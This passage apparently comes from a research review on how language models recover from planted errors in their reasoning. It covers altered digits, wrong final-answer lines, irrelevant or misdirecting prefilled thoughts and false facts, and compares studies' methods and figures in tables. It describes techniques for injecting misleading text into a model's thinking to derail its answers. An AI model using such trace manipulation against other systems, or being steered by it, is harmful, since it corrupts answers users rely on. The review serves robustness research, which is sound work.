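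These models could reason without a length limit before answering, but they often adopted the altered result. In one word problem, Kimi k1.5 had to multiply 6,031,872 by 7. It correctly computed the two partial products, 42,000,000 and 223,104, but gave their sum as the planted 42,225,104 instead of 42,223,104.

Cui and colleagues tried three increasingly explicit ways of making the models check the trace:

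- **Method 1** suggested that the trace might contain errors.
- **Method 2** stated that it did contain errors and told the model to ignore them.
- **Method 3** added to this a fixed opening for the model's reply, which forced it to reconsider the problem.

They scored each reply by the number of altered digits, *d*, and the number of those that reappeared in the answer, *c*:

compromising rate = *d* / (2*d* − *c*)

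The rate is 0.5 if the model adopts none of the altered digits and 1 if it adopts all of them, so a rate of 0.5 means complete resistance. In the word problems, they altered only one digit, which makes it possible to convert the average rates into the share of problems on which the model adopted it:

| Model | No warning | Method 1 | Method 2 | Method 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 67% | 67% | 0% |
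| o3-mini | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| o1 | 33% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Kimi k1.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | not tested |
| Doubao | 100% | 100% | 100% | not tested |

There were only six word problems, so warnings could have appeared to harm o3-mini by chance. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes stopped reasoning without giving a final answer, so its figures are based on even fewer cases.

The other tasks were long additions and multiplications with one to six altered digits. Method 3 again worked best overall, and the models generally resisted the errors better when more digits were wrong, much as Yee and colleagues' models recovered more often from larger errors. The scores for these tasks mix propagation with derailment, because any answer with more wrong digits than the researchers had planted scores 2, the worst possible mark. In one such reply, DeepSeek-R1 worked out seven partial products but left the last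 one out of the sum, a mistake that did not come from the altered trace, and answered 159,973,350,017,180.

Cui and colleagues also changed the structure of altered addition traces. They deleted the passages in which the model reflects on its work, deleted those in which it verifies the result, or inserted irrelevant reasoning about angles. All three changes made the models more resistant, and deleting the reflection helped most. They concluded that altered results matter more than altered structure. This partly contradicts earlier work, which found that structure matters more, but that work was about which traces are useful for training a model, so both findings can be true. In the altered trace they print, the checking passages repeat the wrong total several times and include statements that it is correct. Deleting such passages may have helped by removing apparent confirmations of the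 error, but this does not explain why inserting irrelevant reasoning also helped.

The rates might differ if the trace appeared in the model's own turn. *Seeing Is Not Checking* (Lyu, Shi and Wang, 2026) tested reasoning models on questions about images and moved a false sentence from the model's thinking to the user's prompt. Moving it changed the behaviour of different models in opposite directions.

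### The line that states the answer

*The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) argues that many finished-chain tests unintentionally alter the stated answer. Worked solutions in the usual GSM8K format end with "The answer is X", so corrupting the last steps also corrupts this line.

Garcia divided each chain into thirds and corrupted every eligible step in one third by swapping operators, raising numbers by one, or exchanging words such as "plus" and "minus". Qwen 2.5-3B, a small open model, answered 97% of problems correctly from intact chains. Corrupting the first or middle third did not lower accuracy, but corrupting the last third cut it to 21%. Garcia then removed only the answer line and repeated the test. Corrupting the last third then lowered accuracy from 96% to 92%, and corrupting the middle third caused the largest drop, 6 points.

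A second experiment varied the steps and the final line separately. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Steps | Final line | Qwen 2.5-3B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 100% | 100% |
| Corrupted | Correct | 95% | 99% |
| Correct | Wrong | 40% | 35% |
| Corrupted | Wrong | 2% | 5% |

Garcia concludes that the answer line matters far more than the reasoning. This holds when the line is correct, because corrupting the steps then lowers accuracy by at most 5 points. When the line is wrong, correct steps raise accuracy by 38 points in the smaller model and 31 in the larger, so the models use the steps to some extent.

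The conflicting-answer test applied the third of these conditions, correct steps with a wrong final line, to more models.

| Model | Problems | Accuracy, correct line | Accuracy, wrong line | Gave the planted answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-3B | 500 | 97% | 28% | 63% |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 200 | 33% | 0% | 47% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 200 | 99% | 0% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 500 | 100% | 2% | 98% |
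| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 100 | 99% | 2% | 98% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100 | 100% | 27% | 73% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 100 | 85% | 39% | 30% |
| Qwen3-14B | 200 | 100% | 52% | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5-14B | 100 | 100% | 93% | 6% |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 100 | 96% | 94% | 1% |

The 100% for Qwen 2.5-7B depends on the scoring. The model often put a stray minus sign before its answer, and Garcia ignored the sign. If only exact matches count, the model gave the planted answer in 30% of cases, although it never gave the correct one. The result also depends on the wording of the final line. On the version of the test that Garcia used for the larger Qwen 2.5 models, the 7B model gave the planted answer in 59% of cases, compared with 6% for the 14B model and 1% for the 32B model. The other two 14B models gave it in 30% and 48% of cases, so size alone does not determine the rate.

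The 32B model could answer 30% of the problems with no chain, which might have protected it from the planted answers on those problems. It evidently read the steps on the other 70, where it gave the planted answer only once and was correct on 93%.

Several checks suggest that small models respond to both what the final line says and its position. When Garcia moved the wrong answer to a header before the question, Qwen 2.5-7B gave it in 2% of cases instead of 59%. In a separate test, replacing a wrong final line with a sentence that contained no answer eliminated the planted answers. Qwen 2.5-3B gave the planted answer in 69% of cases when the steps were its own, so the effect does not require an unfamiliar chain. Instruction training does not seem to cause the effect, because the version of Qwen 2.5-7B without that training gave the planted answer more often (90%).

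In *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, Wang and Wei (2026) found little sign of copying in newer models, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, on multiple-choice questions. Removing every sentence that declared an answer changed accuracy by at most about half a percentage point. As they cut more text from the end, accuracy fell smoothly, with no sudden drop when the conclusion disappeared. These results do not contradict Garcia's, because Qwen 2.5-3B also did well without its answer line, and a model may follow a wrong answer line even if it does not need a correct one.

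### Are the steps needed when the model writes them?

A model that copies the last line of a finished chain might still have needed the earlier steps to produce that line. Garcia tested this by stopping Qwen 2.5-3B after each step of its own reasoning and asking for an answer. It was correct on 2% of problems after one step, 14% after two and 27% after three, compared with 56% when it finished. It already had the right answer after the first step on only 3.5% of the problems it eventually solved. The 7B model gave similar results.

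In another test, Garcia gave a model longer and longer portions of a correct chain. Accuracy rose from 2% with no steps to 53% with three and 99% with the whole chain. The answer was therefore rarely available at the start, which counts against the idea that these models settle on an answer and then write a justification. However, such probes measure only what a model can state on demand, and it might hold partial results that it cannot yet express.

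Studies of internal activations support the same conclusion. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) repeated an earlier experiment in which a simple classifier predicts the values in a short algebra problem from a model's activations. In the repeat, the classifier identified the final answer 32% of the time before the model began its trace. In the earlier experiment, it predicted the values with 95% to 100% accuracy once the trace was under way.

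### Which studies the criticism reaches

Garcia proposes three controls for any study that uses corruption to find the load-bearing steps:

1. **A question-only condition.** The model answers without a chain. If it does about as well as with one, its resistance to corrupted steps says nothing about whether it uses them.
2. **A description of the format.** The researchers report where the chains state the final answer.
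3. **Corruption at every position.** They corrupt the beginning, middle and end separately, because a test at one position cannot distinguish a step that does the work from a line that states the result.

The second control identifies the problem, but to measure it, researchers have to repeat the test without the answer line, as Garcia recommends for benchmarks whose chains end with one. The first control also does not show whether the model recomputed only the corrupted step, as GPT-4 may have done in Gao's test.

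The criticism applies most directly to finished-chain tests that leave an answer line in place. It also applies to Cui and colleagues' experiment, which shows how models respond to a wrong result but not whether they would detect a wrong step.

Continuation tests, such as those of von Recum and colleagues, largely avoid this problem because they delete everything after the planted error, including the final line. Lanham and colleagues' test also largely avoids it, although Garcia presents one experiment as a re-run of their protocol. The problem can return if the planted step is the last one and states the answer, or if a reasoning model stated an answer before the cut. Findings that late errors do more damage than early ones therefore need the same check.

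Garcia's evidence has limits. The models range from 3 to 32 billion parameters, most tests used 100 to 500 problems, and removing a line can disrupt a model in other ways. For Qwen 2.5-7B, replacing the answer line with a neutral sentence cut accuracy on intact chains from 61% to 27%, and corrupting the last third then raised it to 39%. Garcia therefore relied on the 76 of 300 problems that the model solved in both formats. On those problems, corrupting the last third lowered accuracy by 97 points with the answer line and by 11 points without it.

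The effect nearly disappears at 32B, but this may not hold for harder material. DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, adopted altered digits in Cui and colleagues' test. A wrong final line in a grade-school problem is easy to check against the steps, whereas one wrong digit in a 15-digit product takes a long calculation to detect.

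## Reasoning models made to continue from a corrupted trace

A reasoning model can write thousands of words before it answers, so one that continues from a planted error has plenty of room to find it. Two studies of this recovery reached nearly opposite conclusions. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy fell by up to 92% of its original level. Von Recum and colleagues reported near-perfect recovery in most cases. The choice of models cannot explain the difference, because five models appear in both studies. Four are R1-Distill models with 7, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, which DeepSeek trained on traces from its much larger model R1. The fifth is EXAONE-Deep-32B, from the South Korean company LG.

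### Unhelpful openings

Yang and colleagues prefilled text directly after the marker that opens the thinking, and left the thinking open so that the model could still change course. They used four kinds of planted text, which they call thoughts. The examples in the table come from a question that asks for *p*(8), where *p* is a polynomial of degree 5 and *p*(*n*) = *n*/(*n*² − 1) for each integer *n* from 2 to 7. The correct answer is 3/56.

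| Kind of thought | How the researchers made it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | They wrote 15 by hand from filler phrases common in the models' own traces | Promises to go step by step, then announces an answer without giving one |
| Irrelevant | They took an R1-Distill trace for another question in the tests | Works out what plants produce by photosynthesis |
| Misdirecting | OpenAI's o4-mini altered the question slightly, and an R1-Distill model solved the altered version | Finds *p*(6) for a polynomial of degree 3 |
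| Incorrect | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model prone to mistakes, answered the right question wrongly | Concludes that *p*(8) = 1/9 |

They also cut the irrelevant and misdirecting thoughts to 10%, 33% and 66% of their length. The 2,064 questions came from five benchmarks: AIME 2024 and MATH-500 (competition mathematics), ARC Challenge and the hardest part of GPQA (science), and HumanEval (programming). Without a planted thought, every R1-Distill model averaged more than 70%.

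All four kinds of injected thoughts lowered accuracy. Irrelevant thoughts, incorrect thoughts and full-length misdirecting thoughts lowered it the most. The 92% drop is relative to the original score, so a model that scored 80% without them would have fallen to about 6%.

In a separate test, Yang and colleagues showed the R1-Distill models the same thoughts and asked whether each one helped answer the question. The large models recognized irrelevant thoughts almost perfectly but failed to recover when the same thoughts were inserted into their own thinking. The researchers conclude that being able to identify an unhelpful thought does not make a model able to recover from it.

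The two tests differ in other ways, though. The identification prompt presented the thought as material to judge and told the model what to look for, such as whether the thought had solved a different question. The researchers also wrote the first words of the model's thinking, because otherwise it tended to solve the problem instead of judging the thought. Tsui's comparison of the user's turn with the model's own suggests that presenting the thought as material to judge could alone produce a large gap.

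Incorrect thoughts are a separate case because the models were poor at identifying them even when asked. They were much less accurate at this than at solving the same questions from scratch. They were far better at approving correct thoughts than at rejecting incorrect ones, so they may have tended to approve any thought that addressed the right question.

Larger models were better at identifying unhelpful thoughts but not at recovering from them. The smallest R1-Distill model tested was about 1.3 times as accurate as the largest, a 70-billion-parameter model, when each continued from an irrelevant thought cut to 10% of its length. The same reversal appeared in the EXAONE Deep family and in s1.1, a family of models fine-tuned to write long thinking. The reversal was weaker when the irrelevant thought was longer, and model size made little difference when the thought was left at full length.

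Yang and colleagues read 30 cases in which the 70-billion-parameter model succeeded after a short irrelevant thought was injected, and 30 in which it failed.

| Result | What the model did | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | Realized during its thinking that it was working on the wrong question | 16 |
| | Returned to the right question only in its response to the user | 9 |
| | Reached the answer by chance, for example on a multiple-choice question | 5 |
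| Wrong answer | Continued along the line of the irrelevant thought | 28 |
| | Returned to the right question but made a mistake | 2 |

One in six of the apparent recoveries was therefore luck. In 29 of the 30 failures, the model had stopped at least once to re-examine its work, but it checked its steps within the irrelevant problem and did not notice that it was solving the wrong problem.

Yang and colleagues also tried prompting the models to check earlier thoughts more carefully. Adding a note to the question that earlier thoughts might contain mistakes changed accuracy by between −5 and +2 percentage points. Ending the planted thought with "But wait, let me think again" raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points after incorrect and full-length misdirecting thoughts, but only to at most about half of what the models scored without a planted thought. After the other kinds of thought, it raised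 accuracy by 2 to 13 points. Even with this ending, larger models did worse than smaller ones after short irrelevant thoughts.

### One altered step in a correct trace

Von Recum and colleagues began with traces in which the model had solved the problem, and altered them at one of five positions between 10% and 90% of the way through. They used seven interventions:

- **Correct step:** another model adds one valid step.
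- **Paraphrase:** another model rewords the whole trace up to that point.
- **Random characters:** a program inserts characters into a step until they make up a third of it.
- **Wikipedia text:** an unrelated paragraph replaces a step.
- **Wrong step:** another model adds a step meant to sound plausible but be false.
- **False fact:** another model invents a mathematical statement that seems useful.
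- **Unrelated opening:** a sentence that starts a line of thought on another topic, such as bias in machine learning, replaces a step.

They applied these interventions to 600 mathematics, 231 science and 326 logic problems and drew eight continuations from each altered trace, about 2.9 million in all. The table gives the percentage of continuations that reached the right answer on the mathematics problems when the intervention came 10% of the way through the trace.

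| Model | Correct step | Wrong step | False fact | Random characters | Wikipedia text | Unrelated opening | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 85.1 | 81.6 | 82.9 | 80.2 | 73.0 | 82.5 | 79.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 97.4 | 96.8 | 98.4 | 89.0 | 93.2 | 94.9 | 86.3 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 93.3 | 91.7 | 94.5 | 94.1 | 93.3 | 90.5 | 77.9 |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 99.3 | 99.1 | 99.1 | 87.7 | 97.1 | 84.0 | 80.4 |
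| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 99.0 | 98.8 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 98.0 | 91.8 | 81.3 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus (14B) | 91.9 | 93.8 | 93.3 | 90.7 | 89.3 | 92.9 | 91.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 98.8 | 97.5 | 98.6 | 98.3 | 94.4 | 94.1 | 83.2 |
| EXAONE-Deep-32B | 99.6 | 99.3 | 99.3 | 99.6 | 93.2 | 48.7 | 99.5 |
| QwQ-32B | 99.4 | 99.4 | 99.6 | 98.5 | 84.7 | 96.6 | 99.1 |

These appear to be ordinary recovery rates, although von Recum and colleagues mostly discuss majority robustness, which produces higher scores. The published standard deviations fit only if each continuation is counted separately. On the logic problems, for example, one entry is 1.000 with a standard deviation of 0.020, which corresponds to one failure in 2,608 continuations and could not come from a count of the 326 problems.

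After a wrong step, six of the nine models still reached the right answer at least 96% of the time, and no model's accuracy was more than 3.5 points lower than after a correct step. False facts had similarly small effects. One was that multiplying any two-digit number by 9 gives 10 less than putting a 5 in front of it. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B immediately rejected this and returned to the equation in the problem, an example of explicit repair. Some of the supposedly wrong steps may have been correct, as the published example was, so the accuracy rates for wrong steps may be too high.

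On the logic problems, the researchers also planted up to five wrong steps 30% of the way into a single trace, with a paragraph of the model's own reasoning between them.

| Model | Accuracy after one wrong step | After three | After five |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 99.8% | 99.3% | 99.1% |
| EXAONE-Deep-32B | 99.8% | 98.8% | 99.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 98.9% | 96.9% | 94.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 98.4% | 94.3% | 93.4% |
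| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 95.0% | 91.5% | 88.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 94.2% | 89.4% | 84.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 63.4% | 48.4% | 45.6% |

Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus did better after five errors (98.2%) than after one (95.9%), so differences of a point or two between columns may mean little.

When one model took over a trace from another, the model that finished it also mattered more than the planted step. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the third model in this swapping test, had a majority robustness of 91% to 94% regardless of which model began the trace, placing it between QwQ-32B and the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

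### Expressions of doubt

Von Recum and colleagues noticed that the models often wrote something like "Wait, no" just after the planted text. To measure this, they had a language model judge whether each of the next 20 sentences cast doubt on the reasoning before it. In unaltered traces, 15.3% of sentences did. The share rose sharply after most interventions, with the smallest rise after a correct step and larger rises after noise or false content. It returned to normal within about five sentences.

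Paraphrasing had the opposite effect. The share was 0.068 in the paraphrased text and 0.076 in what the model wrote next. The paraphrasing model had evidently removed the hesitations, and the reasoning model continued in the more assertive style. Paraphrasing also lowered accuracy more consistently than any other intervention. Von Recum and colleagues conclude that expressing doubt is an important way for models to recover, and that models that don't do so stop too early and make more mistakes.

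The evidence for this is mostly correlational. Traces that ended in the right answer contained only slightly more doubt than those that did not, and nearly all the failures that Yang and colleagues read included at least one re-examination. In a validation test, the classifier also labelled 12% of sentences that expressed no doubt as doubtful, so false positives may account for much of the 0.153. Two of the ten largest groups of sentences it picked out were ordinary mathematics, one about greatest common divisors and the other about periodic functions. The difference in measured doubt between conditions is more reliable than the level measured in each.

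The models also responded differently to paraphrasing, and shorter reasoning was neither necessary nor sufficient for accuracy to fall. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B fits the proposed explanation, since its traces became 62% shorter on average and its accuracy was 18 points lower than after a correct step. QwQ-32B's traces became 44% shorter, but it still answered correctly 99% of the time. Llama-Nemotron-8B's accuracy fell 19 points even though its traces more than tripled in length.

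Some paraphrases may also have changed the content. GPT-5.1 rated 93 of 100 sampled mathematics paraphrases as equivalent to the originals, so such changes could explain part of an 18-point drop but probably not most of it.

To test more directly whether adding doubt improves recovery, von Recum and colleagues appended the word "Wait" to the planted text on the logic problems. At the earliest position, this raised majority robustness by 0.9 points after a wrong step, 1.1 points after a false fact and 20.5 points after an unrelated opening. Most models already recovered from almost all wrong steps, so there was little left to gain. Tsui found a much larger effect in models without reasoning training.

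Von Recum and colleagues found a large gain after unrelated openings, whereas Yang and colleagues' longer phrase added only 2 to 13 points after irrelevant thoughts. The studies used different measures, and majority robustness can exaggerate a gain. But von Recum and colleagues' task was also easier, because the model had only one stray sentence to discard and could return to its own correct reasoning. No experiment has varied these two factors separately.

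### The cost of recovery in added length

Recovering from an error may take a model many more tokens. Von Recum and colleagues compared the length of each continued trace with the original, excluding the inserted text. In eight of the nine models, a wrong step made the trace 9% to 32% longer on average. But a correct step from another model also changed the length, by between −0.3% and +14%. Subtracting that change leaves an increase of 3 to 18 percentage points that could be due to the step being wrong.

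The ninth model, Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, wrote traces about five times as long after both a wrong step (+390%) and a correct one (+404%), so error repair does not explain the increase. A wrong step lengthened traces by an average of 16% across the other eight models, but by 58% when Phi-4 is included.

Irrelevant material added more length than false statements did. Excluding Phi-4, length increased by 11% to 66% with false facts, 21% to 146% with unrelated openings, and 53% to 665% with Wikipedia text. The smallest model had the 665% increase. Under a tight length limit, some of these slow recoveries would count as failures.

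### Why the two studies disagree

| | Yang and colleagues | Von Recum and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning before the planted text | None | 10% to 90% of the model's own correct trace |
| Planted text | A tenth of a trace up to a complete one, or a short passage of filler | One step, except when paraphrasing |
| Problems | Whole benchmarks, or the part for which they had an incorrect thought | Only problems that every model had solved |
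| Comparison | The same model with nothing planted | Mainly the other interventions |

Von Recum and colleagues consider the earlier study's design less realistic and closer to an attack through the prompt, because it does not use the model's own reasoning. They do not test whether this difference between the studies matters.

Both studies also inserted text on an unrelated subject, and their results on this test are closer than their summaries suggest. EXAONE-Deep-32B recovered from more than 99% of early wrong steps in mathematics, but from only 49% of early insertions of unrelated text (52% in science and 41% in logic). The R1-Distill models show something like the reversal that Yang and colleagues reported. In logic, the 7-billion-parameter model recovered from 90% of early insertions of unrelated text, compared with 65% for the 14-billion model and 86% for the 32-billion model. After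 an early wrong step, the two larger models did better than the smallest (98% and 99%, against 93%). Part of the disagreement between the studies therefore comes from the type of error inserted, since unrelated text can disrupt these models more than a wrong step does.

The much larger losses that Yang and colleagues found still need an explanation. Some possible explanations are supported by other experiments, and some are still conjecture.

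#### Correct reasoning before the planted text

The best evidence on this point comes from *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (Li and Goyal, 2025). Li and Goyal cut traces from 15 open reasoning models at the start or after 20%, 40%, 60% or 80%, then added the first fifth of the same model's trace for a different question as a distraction. This closely resembled Yang and colleagues' shorter irrelevant thoughts. On mathematics problems that all 15 models had solved eight times out of eight, the models recovered 74.9% of the time on average, ranging from 29% to 98%.

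Recovery was worst when the distraction came at the start, and markedly better when it came after 20% of the trace. This surprised Li and Goyal, because models usually begin by restating the question, which does little to solve it. They repeated the test, keeping the first paragraph of the original trace before the distraction. Average recovery rose above 83.5% in 13 of the 15 models, and the other two improved but stayed below 60%.

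Even a restatement of the question therefore helps a model return to it. Yang and colleagues' models had no such text in their thinking, while von Recum and colleagues' models always had some of their own work before the intervention. This explanation has direct experimental support, at least for distractions, but Li and Goyal did not test wrong solutions to the right problem.

#### The choice of problems

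Li and Goyal also ran their test on the problems each model had solved, whether or not the other models had solved them. Average recovery in mathematics was then about 54%, 21 points lower than on the shared problems. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B fell from 73.5% to 45.8%, and QwQ-32B from 79.7% to 62.6%. The individual sets may include problems that a model solves only some of the time, so part of the gap might appear even without any distraction.

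The two main studies also differ in how they used R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B to select problems. Von Recum and colleagues kept only problems that this small model and all the others had solved. Yang and colleagues needed it to make mistakes, so their test of incorrect thoughts covers only questions that it got wrong at least once in five attempts. That left 1,240 of the 2,064 questions, including 28 of the 30 from AIME 2024 but only 146 of the 500 from MATH-500. No one has run both kinds of intervention on the same problems, so it is unknown how much this difference in selection contributes to the studies' disagreement.

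#### Text from another source

Several results suggest that unfamiliar text is not the main explanation for Yang and colleagues' results, even though their models had not written most of the thoughts they had to continue. QwQ-32B could finish a weaker model's trace almost as well as its own, and Li and Goyal's distractions hurt performance even though each came from the model being tested.

*Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* (2025) shows that a model's own wrong start can also lower its accuracy. The researchers sampled answers to AIME 2024 questions from R1-Distill models and QwQ-32B, and chose ten wrong answers per model, each to a question that the model had also answered correctly at least once. They kept the first 15% of each wrong answer, added no text from another source, and had the same model continue it 16 times. Accuracy was nearly 20 points lower than when the model started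 freely. The exact figure is uncertain because there were only ten questions per model, and some of the openings may not yet have contained a mistake.

#### The length of the planted text

A model continuing from a long wrong solution must abandon more text than one discarding a single sentence. Yang and colleagues' results fit this, since full-length misdirecting thoughts did much more damage than those cut to 10% of their length. *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a pattern that also fits, in traces without planted errors. After a model makes an early wrong assumption, its later reasoning tends to justify that assumption. In one geometry problem, the model wrongly assumed that certain points lay on a circle, and it reached the right answer only after the researchers cut the trace before that assumption and had the model restart from there.

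*Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) varies the length of the wrong prefix in finer steps. It cuts wrong answers to 131 MATH-500 questions at 10% intervals, from 10% to 90% of their length, and samples 32 continuations from each cut to measure how accuracy declines as the prefix gets longer. But a longer prefix may also contain more mistakes and come closer to a conclusion, so even this design cannot isolate the effect of length.

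Phan and colleagues found that brief errors planted at the very start of a trace can also corrupt a model's thinking. A single wrong step may therefore be more harmful there than 10% of the way in, the earliest position von Recum and colleagues tested, by which point the model has usually restated the question.

#### A stated answer in the planted text

In Yang and colleagues' printed examples, the full-length misdirecting and incorrect thoughts end with a line headed "Final Answer" and a boxed result, 1/15 in one case and 1/9 in the other. The model can still continue thinking at that point, but because it has just read a final answer, it may simply stop and repeat the result. In Garcia's experiments, some small models readily copied such a line from a finished chain.

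The effect of "But wait, let me think again" is consistent with this explanation. It helped most after incorrect and full-length misdirecting thoughts, where stopping would otherwise be the obvious next step. It helped much less after irrelevant thoughts, where a model that keeps going may only recheck the wrong problem. The explanation is conjecture, but researchers could test it by removing the last lines of Yang and colleagues' full-length thoughts and repeating the experiment.

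## How task difficulty, position and type of error affect the outcome

Von Recum and colleagues reported near-perfect recovery on problems that every model in their study had already solved. A planted error may do more damage on problems that a model can only just solve. Jia and Mu tested this mainly on Gemma-2-9B-IT, a Google model without reasoning training. Without planted errors, it solved 86.5% of their GSM8K problems, 74.8% of their MMLU questions and 57.9% of their BIG-Bench Hard questions.

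Jia and Mu altered one step of a correct trace, cut the trace there and had the model continue. They used two kinds of numerical error on GSM8K and five kinds of false or misleading statement on MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard. In one MMLU example, they replaced a step about mitochondria with the claim that the answer was clearly the Golgi apparatus because it produces a cell's energy. This gave them 21,238 continuations, about three per question. The table shows the percentage that ended in a wrong answer, which they count as propagation.

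| Planted error | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes a number | 8.6 | – | – |
| Swaps an operator, such as + for − | 2.6 | – | – |
| Asserts a wrong answer with certainty | – | 31.0 | 43.8 |
| Rules out the correct answer | – | 26.4 | 43.4 |
| Reverses a conclusion | – | 24.5 | 43.5 |
| Adds a misleading analogy | – | 20.5 | 41.3 |
| Negates a factual claim | – | 8.5 | 32.4 |
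| **All errors** | **3.9** | **22.3** | **40.9** |

Propagation rises as the model's accuracy falls, but the bottom row reflects both difficulty and type of error. GSM8K was the easiest set and the only one with numerical errors, so its propagation rate of 3.9% could be low because the problems were easy or because numerical errors do little harm. Comparing MMLU with BIG-Bench Hard is fairer because both sets received the same five errors. Each error led to more wrong answers on BIG-Bench Hard than on MMLU, by 13 to 24 percentage points.

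### Separating difficulty from the type of error

To separate the two influences, Jia and Mu tested the missing combinations. They reworded the five text errors so that each stated a wrong number, and planted them in GSM8K traces. They also planted numerical errors in harder tasks, including multistep arithmetic, a BIG-Bench Hard task in which the model evaluates long expressions. The first two rows of the table below form their two-by-two comparison. The other rows come from other results in the paper.

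| Task | Wrong after text errors | Wrong after numerical errors |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 6.5% | 3.9% |
| Multistep arithmetic | 18.6% | 64.5% |
| Boolean expressions | 22.6% | 18.9% |
| Object counting | 24.2% | 16.2% |
| Formal logic, abstract algebra and college mathematics (MMLU) | 41% to 52% | 7% to 19% (range also covers high-school mathematics) |

Difficulty matters for both types of error. From GSM8K to multistep arithmetic, the rate of wrong answers rose by 12 points after text errors and by 61 points after numerical errors. The size of the numerical error made little difference, unlike in Yee and colleagues' experiments. The rate within each task changed by at most four points whether Jia and Mu added one to a number or more than doubled it.

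They conclude that difficulty matters far more than the type of error. In a regression on 28,584 continuations, difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the improvement in fit and type of error for 0.8%. But the regression doesn't cleanly separate the two, because the highest of its four difficulty levels contains only numerical errors on multistep arithmetic. The 64.5% rate of wrong answers after those errors therefore counts as an effect of difficulty, even though text errors on the same task produced wrong answers only 18.6% of the time.

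The mathematical MMLU subjects show the opposite pattern, with text errors doing far more damage than numerical ones. A wrong number matters in a long calculation because the model needs it for the next step. Jia and Mu suggest that in logic and counting tasks the altered numbers were mostly irrelevant, so the model could ignore them. If so, the effect of an error depends on whether it changes something the model needs, and neither type is more harmful in general.

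### False facts and what the model knows

The MMLU results also show when a model accepts a false fact. All the questions have four options, and Jia and Mu used the same five errors throughout, so the format cannot explain differences between subjects.

| MMLU subject | Accuracy without an error | Wrong after an error | Continuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-school psychology | 93% | 7.5% | 321 |
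| High-school biology | 88% | 13.9% | 840 |
| Clinical knowledge | 75% | 18.4% | 603 |
| Conceptual physics | 68% | 27.0% | 492 |
| Econometrics | 52% | 34.0% | 200 |
| Abstract algebra | 38% | 49.5% | 105 |

Global facts had the highest rate of the 29 subjects, at 53.7%, though based on only 54 continuations. The pattern suggests that a model resists a false statement when it knows enough about the subject to contradict it.

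Negating a fact did the least damage on MMLU (8.5%), while confidently asserting a wrong answer did the most (31.0%). Some of the harm may therefore come from the model adopting a stated answer, as small models did in Garcia's finished-chain tests, rather than accepting a false fact. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* guards against this confound by corrupting the reasoning and the final answer separately in a test of models that grade solutions.

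### The missing control

Jia and Mu do not report a control with a harmless edit. Greedy decoding makes the outcome of an unaltered trace predictable, but any edit, even a harmless one, can change the model's later reasoning, and that change is more likely to lead to a wrong answer on a hard problem. Some of the rise in wrong answers with difficulty could therefore occur even if the planted text contained no error.

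With numerical errors injected, the model answered incorrectly 18.9% of the time on boolean expressions and 16.2% on object counting. If those errors were mostly irrelevant to the two tasks, they acted much like a harmless edit, and these rates roughly estimate how often the model fails without a harmful error. Text errors produced rates only 4 and 8 percentage points higher, so most of the supposed propagation on these tasks may be ordinary failure.

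The same reasoning supports a real effect on other tasks. On multistep arithmetic, the wrong-answer rate was 46 percentage points higher after numerical errors than after text errors, so a general sensitivity to edits cannot explain most of the 64.5%. In the three mathematical MMLU subjects, the rate was at least 22 points higher after text errors than after numerical ones. Models are probably more likely to follow a planted error on harder tasks, but the published percentages also include failures that the error did not cause.

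### How the scoring affects the results

Jia and Mu had Anthropic's Claude Haiku judge Gemma's 15,336 correct answers under four sets of instructions. The share it labelled as silent recoveries ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. The propagation rate stayed the same only because they did not re-judge the wrong answers, so its stability is not evidence that the rate is accurate.

In one borderline case, the classification depends on the instructions. The planted error is that "not(True)" evaluates to True. The model then evaluates "not(True) and False" as "False and False", which uses the correct value without mentioning the mistake. This counts as a correction under the instructions used for the main results, because the model computed with the right value, but as a silent recovery under a stricter definition.

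Two human annotators independently labelled 500 continuations and agreed on 97.4% of them. They labelled 86 of the 119 supposed self-corrections as silent. The strictest definition of a correction matched their labels in 84% of the cases compared, while the instructions used for the main results matched in 63%. The published self-correction rates, such as 36.3% on MMLU, are therefore too high.

The annotators also found errors in the propagation rate on BIG-Bench Hard. Of 35 answers that the scoring program had marked wrong, 14 were right. In most of these cases, the program had mistaken a stray letter "A" for the answer. In a small random sample, the annotators counted 6 of 25 BIG-Bench Hard answers as wrong, while the program had counted 11. They found 4 wrong answers out of 27 on MMLU and none out of 8 on GSM8K. The order of the three sets stays the same, but BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU are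 closer than in the main results. Multistep arithmetic has numerical answers, so the stray-letter mistake should not affect its 64.5% rate.

### Two other models

Jia and Mu repeated the experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Each cell gives the accuracy without an injected error, followed by the share of answers that were wrong after an error was injected.

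| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
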